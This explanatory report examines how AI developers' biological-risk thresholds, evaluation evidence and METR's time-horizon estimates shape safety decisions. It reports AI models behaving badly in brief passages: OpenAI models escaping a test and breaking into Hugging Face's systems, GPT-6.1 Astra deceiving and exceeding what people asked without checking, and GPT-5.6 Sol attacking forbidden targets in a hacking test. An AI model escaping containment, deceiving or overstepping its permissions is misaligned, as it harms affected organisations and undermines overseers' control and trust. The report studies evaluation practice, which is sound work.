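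A false alarm that kept AI tools from people defending against cyberattacks could cause some of the harm that the warning was meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The philosopher Alex Broadbent made a similar point about the pandemic. According to BlueSci, a Cambridge University magazine, he argued that governments should have weighed the danger of the virus against the damage to schooling and the economy, instead of starting from the most pessimistic outcome.

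Repeated warnings can also become less effective. Suppose evaluators warn whenever the probability of danger is at least 1%. Even if their probabilities are accurate, about 99 of every 100 warnings near that threshold will be false alarms. These false alarms are an expected result of the rule, but people who judge evaluators by their record may stop listening, much as newspapers criticised the British modellers when deaths stayed below the highest curve. Readers also learn less from a warning when it applies to every model. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models".

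Companies can profit from alarm too. Warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability, and OpenAI's update on Astra included a perfect score on a hacking benchmark. Restrictions can protect a business as well as the public. Those on Claude Fable 5 cover biology, but also machine-learning work that could help Anthropic's rivals. None of this proves that the warnings are insincere. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which would be a costly step to take only for publicity. A warning without any delay or restriction deserves more suspicion.

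### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

Both sides are judging which error is worse. Restricting a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous sets the cut-off at 50%, which makes sense only if a miss (failing to restrict a dangerous model) is no worse than a false alarm (restricting a safe one). Someone who would restrict a model at 1% thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Both people would still leave a model unrestricted if it had a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and restrict it if the chance were 80%. Better evidence can therefore settle many practical disputes without changing either person's values, by moving the estimated chance out of the range between their cut-offs.

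For biology, that means larger laboratory trials, repeated with newer models. CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately, with and without the model. When a model fails a test, evaluators could also publish how its score changed as they put in more effort. A score that stopped rising after months of work would be fairly good evidence that an attacker with fewer resources would fail too.

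Developers could also follow up on their own precautionary decisions. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and might remove them if it did not. If companies reported what later testing found whenever they could not rule out a danger, readers could see how often such warnings are right. Anthropic also monitors how often its filters block harmless conversations. Publishing that rate, with some description of the work they interrupted, would help others estimate the harm done by a false alarm.

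## How threat scenarios and thresholds decide the result of a frontier model report

In March 2020, SAGE's plan depended on one scenario, in which no vaccine arrived in time. AI companies also choose scenarios before they see any results. Each leading developer has published a safety framework that lists the dangers the company tests for and sets its capability thresholds. Biological misuse is a good subject for comparing the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because all three set thresholds for it.

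### The imagined attacker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process of making one without human help.

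Anthropic's threat scenario involves a similar amateur. The ASL-3 threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, kept the amateur but narrowed the weapons to chemical and biological ones that could do catastrophic damage. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

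Google DeepMind defines attackers by their resources, and the first critical level for these weapons in its *Frontier Safety Framework* concerns help to actors with low to medium resources. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report* describes the danger as "additional expected harm at a severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
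|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Person or group with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actor with low to medium resources |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Tools available in 2023 (in the tests of Claude Opus 4) | Harm expected without the model |
| Harm | Use of a known biological or chemical threat | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
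| Evidence | Scores above marks set in advance, then an overall judgment | Failure to show that the model is far enough below the threshold (2025 version) | Early-warning tests, then an overall assessment |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy (2025 version) | Internal governance bodies |

The choice of baseline alone can change a report's result. In an invented example, 10% of novices pass a test with the tools of 2021, 15% pass with those of 2023, and 30% pass with a new model. The model's uplift is 3x against the 2021 baseline and 2x against the 2023 baseline. A company with a threshold of 2.5x would restrict the model only if it used the 2021 baseline.

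OpenAI decides whether a model is High by comparing it with the tools of 2021, but the safeguards it then applies can also depend on today's competitors. If a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It has to announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival.

The definition of harm excludes some dangers before testing begins. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Overreliance on AI, which came top in the 2023 vote by 1,000 Americans, would probably fail the last condition because it builds up slowly and people could respond to it. Prioritising sudden catastrophes is defensible, but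 a reader of OpenAI's results might not realise that they leave out slower harms.

Thresholds can also leave out some attackers. OpenAI's High level covers novices making known weapons, and Critical covers experts making new ones. A model could help trained biologists make a known weapon but be too technical for a novice to use. Such a model would cross neither threshold, although an attack by the biologists might kill as many people. Google DeepMind's wording would cover those biologists if they had only modest resources.

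### What evidence crosses the line

A threshold such as "meaningful assistance" has no number in it, so companies need to connect it to test scores. OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude without further testing that the model is not High. If some are above, it can declare the High threshold crossed or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. The final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

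The numerical cut-off therefore affects the result more when scores are low, because a low score can end the inquiry, while a high one usually leads to more discussion. Ending the inquiry at a low score is sensible if the automated tests rarely miss a dangerous model. OpenAI takes steps to make misses less likely. It tests versions of the model that hardly ever refuse requests, gives them the best tools it has, and treats the resulting score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

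Anthropic's May 2025 policy instead required evidence that a model was below the threshold, so an ambiguous result could leave a model below the threshold at OpenAI and above it at Anthropic. In practice the difference has been smaller, since OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

A threshold also has to be reachable on the test. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the company associated a fivefold uplift with significant risk, but the internet group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Only the lower threshold of 2.8 times, which corresponded to a score of 70%, could have affected the decision.

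Google DeepMind based its expected-harm threshold on published research, case studies, expert surveys and staff judgment. It calls the resulting estimates "highly uncertain" because historical data on such attacks is so scarce, and it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. That is a reasonable use of rough estimates, but a scenario with a low estimate may get less testing, which would leave the company with less evidence that could show the estimate was wrong.

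Employees make the final decisions at all three companies. At OpenAI, leaders can accept or reject the safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic has added external review of some of its risk reports. In the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes improvements in the latest version but calls its new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment. SAGE at least advised ministers whom voters could remove, whereas an AI company chooses the scenario, runs the tests and acts on the result itself.

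### How the biological thresholds changed

Companies also rewrite their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model was "medium" if it gave experts meaningfully better help with making a known threat. It was "high" if it enabled someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to make a known threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new one. It was "critical" if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enabled anyone to make a known one without further training, or could make a threat without human help.

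In April 2025, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, since neither required the company to do anything. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, each of the two remaining levels corresponds to specific commitments. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified and outsiders cannot study it fully.

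The revision changed the status of at least one model. OpenAI had rated o1, released in 2024, as medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Under the new framework, o1 would have no level. Its safeguards would have been the same, since the old rules allowed the release of medium models, but readers would have lost an early sign that models were becoming useful to experts. ChatGPT agent would probably have been high under either version, because both define that level using much the same novice.

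The revision could also affect how OpenAI develops a more dangerous model. In 2023, a model that enabled people with no training to make a known biological weapon would have been critical, and OpenAI could have continued developing it only if safeguards brought the risk down to "high" or below. Under the 2025 wording it would be High, so OpenAI would need security controls during development but could leave the safeguards against misuse until release. This change appears in a line of a table, and OpenAI's reason for dropping the lower levels does not explain it. One argument for the change is that the public cannot misuse a model that OpenAI has not released, but allowing development to continue before those safeguards exist is still a value judgment.

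Google DeepMind, by contrast, added Tracked Capability Levels alongside its critical levels in some domains in April 2026, as it explains in an update to its earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). More levels give readers more warning, but they also require the company to set and defend more thresholds.

Anthropic's revisions may have affected a closer decision. Its May 2025 policy had a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for example by speeding up its existing work. Version 3.0 replaced this with a threshold for models that could help attackers, such as expert-backed teams, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), part of an archive of companies' terms, lists a further clarification in version 3.3.

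Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the new threshold in June 2026, might have crossed the old one. Anthropic thought the model could help well-resourced attackers, and that help might have been enough under the old threshold, which did not require a state programme to produce anything worse than COVID-19. The new wording concentrates on the very worst outcomes, while the old wording also covered serious but more familiar ones. Nobody can be sure how Anthropic would have applied the old wording to this model, but the choice of wording could well have decided the result.

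Version 3.0 also changed what follows from a result. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version combines recommendations for the whole industry with narrower commitments by Anthropic, some of which depend on what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) argued that one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It had also found thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models easily passed quick biological tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and better models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

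Some revisions only make a threshold easier to understand. In April 2026, Anthropic rewrote its definition of a model that doubles the pace of AI research after readers found the wording unclear.

### A laboratory trial under two thresholds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives the full results of the laboratory trial that CSIS described. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The trial is the largest and longest randomised test so far of whether AI helps novices with complex laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together represented rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did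 not know which participants had AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the whole workflow. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. By a rough calculation, the AI group was 0.8 times as likely to finish as the internet group, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have made finishing much less likely or nearly three times as likely.

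The individual tasks gave more information because more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better at four of the five, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

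Suppose a company uses the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, below which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. (Anthropic applied it to a different test, based on written plans.) The whole interval for a typical task is below 2.8, so the company can release the model without extra safeguards. If the company instead sets the threshold at 2, because it thinks doubling an attacker's chances is already too much, the best estimate is still below the threshold but the interval extends above it. The company could then still release the model if it restricts models only when it has good evidence of danger, but not if it has to rule the danger out.

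A threshold based on expected harm requires more assumptions. If 20 groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. An uplift of 1.4, the best estimate, adds 80 expected deaths, and an uplift of 2.62 adds 324. If the company's limit is 100 extra expected deaths a year, the best estimate is acceptable. But if a successful attack would kill a million people, the same uplift of 1.4 adds 800 expected deaths, far over the limit.

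The novices' results are the same in both cases, but the verdict changes because of the assumed death toll, which no laboratory trial can measure. SAGE was in a similar position in March 2020, when its strategy depended less on its estimate of how far restrictions would slow the virus than on its assumption about a vaccine.

Both calculations also assume that AI has the same effect on a whole attack as on one task. If AI made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of five independent steps, it would make them 5.4 times as likely to complete all five. The trial is evidence against an effect that large, because the rough interval for finishing the workflow only goes up to 2.8. But a company that tested only single steps would have to choose how to combine the results, and could get almost any answer between 1.4 and 5.4.

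The choice of task can matter even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems. ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The best estimate is well above the 2.8 mark, which the laboratory result stayed below.

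This may be partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination or recognising healthy cells by eye. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers also point out that experts write many biology benchmarks in technical language, so a model's high score may overstate how much it would help a novice, who might not know what to ask or might miss a wrong answer. A company that worries mostly about laboratory skill should therefore give the laboratory trial more weight. A company that worries about trained people who need help with planning or design has more reason to use the computer tasks, although the participants in those were also novices.

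The definition of "novice" affects what such studies show. Ten participants in the computer study came from fields such as English and philosophy, and answered the written questions over two months. They would not meet OpenAI's definition of a novice, which requires a relevant technical background. If they succeed, a biology student probably could too, but their failure would be only weak evidence that a biology student would fail. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, so they were closer to the attacker OpenAI imagines.

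In biology, then, the scenario influences the verdict at least as much as it did in the pandemic. The numerical cut-off matters less than it did on the American risk map, where a county's admissions and occupied beds automatically determined its level, because an AI company can still decide either way after seeing a score.

### What experts think of thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how such thresholds should work. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries). They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI specialists from government, business, universities and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree)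 to 2 (strongly agree).

They most strongly rejected the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which scored −1.43. Having companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03, and having only governments set them scored −0.42. Thresholds set by panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. Yet the companies wrote all three frameworks that now govern the most capable models.

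Respondents were more confident about who might distort a threshold than about how to set one. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44). They agreed most strongly, out of all the statements in the survey, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They favored basing capability thresholds on threat scenarios (1.05) over basing them on studies of human uplift (0.61). On average, they were exactly neutral about a strict rule against releasing models that exceed a risk threshold, mainly because they thought the available risk estimates were too unreliable.

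Respondents were similarly unsure about making thresholds numerical. That statement scored 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share for any statement. This is somewhat at odds with the strong support for verification, because a number is easier for outsiders to check. Perhaps respondents feared that a precise number would hide how uncertain it was.

Respondents from industry were less keen on outside scrutiny. On whether companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, they averaged 0.5 and everyone else averaged 1.33. Only about a fifth of those who named their sector worked in the private sector, so a sample with more company staff would have been less enthusiastic overall. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds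 are.

Input from the general public scored 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from researchers and 1.04 for input from the people most affected. Some respondents doubted that the public knows enough to contribute.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

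This is strong evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can lead it to give up a major upgrade. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had expected the model to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. That independence may have made its failures more serious, since a model that works alone has more opportunity to exceed its instructions before anyone notices. The cancellation was also less disruptive than it might have been, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Customers lost an upgrade but still had access to a similar model.

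Only part of the standard was public. The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for deception, but it lists arguments that OpenAI can use to show that a model would not cause severe harm by itself. One is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors" such as deception. Nobody outside the company could use that phrase to predict which models would pass.

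Later documents gave more detail about the process. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds", but gave no figures for the thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and that new monitoring added about 20% to computing requirements. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described the company's three main methods,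 which are fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

OpenAI had also published some scores for the previous model. It built a test from the hardest tasks in a hacking evaluation, with tempting targets that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Readers therefore know one score that accompanied a release under the stricter rules, but not the worst score OpenAI would have accepted or how GPT-6.1 Astra did on the same test.

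Without that information, it is hard to judge how serious the failure was. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, while Gangwar's headline suggests a model that nobody should have considered releasing. Both descriptions could fit the same results, because each depends on a judgment about how much deception is tolerable. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI set the bar before testing the model or decided after seeing the results that they were bad enough to cancel the release.

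## How modelling choices move METR's time-horizon estimates

METR, a non-profit evaluator, publishes the analysis code and data behind its time-horizon chart, one of the best-known capability dashboards. Statisticians, bloggers and METR's own staff have reworked the numbers, so readers can see how much each modelling choice changes the result. Nobody outside OpenAI can do a similar check on whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed if the bar had been slightly lower.

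If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR estimates that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### From tasks to a curve

From January 2026 until a revision in November, the chart used 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer.

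To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. About four people usually attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

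Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

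horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.1, so the 80% horizon with these values is about 1.2 hours. The 90% horizon is only about 18 minutes. A model with the same 12-hour midpoint but a steeper curve would be much more dependable on short tasks. With β = 1, its horizon would be 3 hours at 80% and 1 hour 20 minutes at 90%.

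### Choosing the success rate

A 50% success rate is statistically convenient. At that rate 1/p − 1 equals 1, so β drops out of the formula. A few faulty tasks also affect the midpoint of the curve less than the top, where models rarely fail and each failure matters a lot.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, about 20 seconds in the example, but METR does not publish one. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, explained for METR in January 2026 that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. With 300 tasks, a 99% reliable model should fail about three and a 98% reliable one about six. With 30 tasks, even the less reliable model would probably fail none or one, so nobody could tell the two apart. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate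 every model's 99% horizon as zero.

The 50% and 80% time horizons follow similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. This is a reasonable guess about how fast those horizons grow, but it doesn't establish how long they are.

A 50% horizon is useful to people who can easily check the result and try again, such as a programmer with automated tests. It may also be useful to someone worried about hackers, who can often fail without serious consequences. But trying again helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Five attempts would therefore solve at most about two thirds of those tasks, compared with 97% if each attempt had an independent 50% chance.

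Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot. A hospital that wanted a model to check prescriptions would learn little from a 12-hour horizon at 50%. A government worried about attacks might want the horizon at a success rate below 50%, since one success in five could be enough for an attacker. At 20%, the example model's horizon is about 120 hours, but this is an extrapolation, because no task in the set takes more than 30 hours. The choice of success rate is a value judgment, because it depends on how much harm a failure does compared with the good, or the damage, that a success does.

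Some critics object to using any single success rate for tasks of all lengths. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that doing so probably understates how fast models are catching up with people. People, like models, are likely to fail more often at longer tasks, so a model could match them on very long tasks while succeeding less than half the time. The post acknowledges that its own estimates are sensitive to the human timings.

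### Between 5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis by Alexander Barry. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured. The table gives some of the results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages in the analysis.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
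| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | just over 2 h |
| Same steepness (β) for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Rough correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The 9-hour result is the strangest, because counting every short task as passed gives the model a better record but a shorter 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalises these failures heavily. A failure where the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as much as one where it predicted 50%. A flatter curve reduces the penalty because it predicts less success on short tasks, but it also predicts more success on very long ones.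 There are too few very long tasks to correct this, so the 50% point moves out to 12 hours. Without the short failures, the fitted curve is steeper and reaches 50% at 9 hours. The same change nearly doubles the 80% horizon, as one would expect for a better record.

Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable alternatives cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. He tested the methods by leaving out a group of similar tasks and predicting how each model would do on them. Giving every model's curve the same steepness produced the best predictions, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours. That is a good technical reason, independent of how worried anyone is about AI, to prefer 8 hours to 12.

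The next choice is whether to count the 34 of 228 tasks that are public, since a model might have been trained on them. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than the model before it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the research tasks. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

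Errors in the human times make the longest horizons too long on average. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task is more likely to be listed among the longest if its time was overestimated, so the longest listed times tend to be too long. To correct for this, he added further random errors to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no errors. The correction is very uncertain, and he could not rule out any value from zero to 60%.

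All the 50% figures in the table fall inside METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR calculates the interval by repeating the analysis on random selections of its tasks, so the interval reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks were included. It does not account for errors in the human times.

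Suppose a developer's policy called for stronger security once a model's 50% horizon passed 10 hours (an invented threshold). Opus 4.6 would pass it under METR's standard method, but not under any of the other analyses in the table. If the developer instead had to rule out a horizon above 10 hours, it would need to strengthen security whichever analysis it used, because the interval extends to 66 hours.

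On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation. An unnecessary term had made the curves too flat, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Why the doubling time is sturdier

METR's best-known finding is that time horizons have been doubling at a fairly steady rate. Many errors that change a single model's horizon barely affect this rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa considers the long-run trend, which he puts at one doubling every six to seven months, more important than any model's exact horizon.

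A reanalysis from late November 2026 supports him. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that no human had completed and small numbers of timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

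Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the times for those tasks would be too short and the true trend would be faster than the chart shows. Kwa reports a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. Overestimating the longest tasks twofold might not matter much over the whole chart, because it would add only one doubling and task lengths already span about 13, a factor of about 10,000. The same error could matter a lot to a claim that progress has recently sped up, because that claim depends on the last few doublings.

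The gap between two successive models is an even weaker basis for such a claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. At that pace, horizons would double every two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead the 7 hours 11 minutes estimated from the private tasks, and Opus 4.5's is still about 5 hours, the doubling time is nearly five months.

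The doubling time also depends on the tasks and years included. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A horizon of 12 hours must double almost four times to reach a working month of 167 hours, which would take about 11 months at the rate since 2024 and about two years at the long-run rate.

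Even a reliable record of past time horizons doesn't determine future ones. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four different growth curves to the data. They matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth but question what each doubling means. They reanalysed the 228 tasks with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart's logarithmic axis.

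Correcting for this substantially changed the horizons of some models from the GPT-4 era, but hardly affected those of the strongest. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. The chart may therefore be a better record of how models' general ability at these tasks has grown than of how many hours of human work they can do.

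### The dispute over tasks and human timings

Critics of the chart have mostly attacked the choice of tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 (2025) pointed out that leading models' horizons rose from one hour to four during 2025, but the original set had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but it failed all six lasting two to four hours, and its horizon was only 59 minutes. Descriptions of the tasks are public, and many tasks involve hacking contests or machine learning, which developers train their models to do anyway. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon a lot by improving the model on a few kinds of task, even without meaning to influence the chart.

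The post also suggested that METR's choice of curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that many other curves produce the same trend. Barry's analysis and the reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian support this. The objection about training is harder to answer, and Kwa, writing for METR, largely concedes it. Developers can train a model on anything that a program can grade, so it is difficult to build program-graded tasks that don't overestimate how the model would do in ordinary work.

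METR also defends its estimates by pointing to similar exponential trends in other fields. The horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. In a discussion on Transformer, a news site about AI, the writer Nathan Witkin replied that the tests in these other fields share the same faults. He said that many of their human completion times are guesses, that their tasks are unrealistic too, and that developers train heavily for them. If he is right, the similar trends are weaker evidence than they seem, because tests with the same bias will give similar results.

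To measure how much its tasks differ from ordinary work, METR rated them on 16 "messiness" features, which make real work harder to specify and check. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than 8. METR says models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of letting a program score it.

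Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's kind of task are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continued, METR's doubling time would be reliable for its own tasks but misleading about real work.

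Both of Naam's comparisons are rough. He had to infer the METR-style horizons from a different index, and four months is a short time to measure a trend. Some of the tasks staff gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. But a 33-fold gap is far larger than anything in Barry's analysis, so the choice between clean tasks and real ones probably affects the result much more than the choice of curve.

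METR's human timings come from workers who have little background on each task. METR compares them to freelancers or new employees, and says their times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in their own job. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes the times shorter. If three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up after 8, METR's method gives 2.9 hours. Counting the fourth as needing at least 8 hours would give at least 3.7. Kwa defends leaving failures out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He calls such conventions judgment calls and says the most important thing was to apply them consistently.

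### The November 2026 revision

By May 2026 the best models had outgrown the tasks, and METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a revision on 20 November, two weeks after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of whose evidence Anthropic redacted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. (R&D is research and development.)

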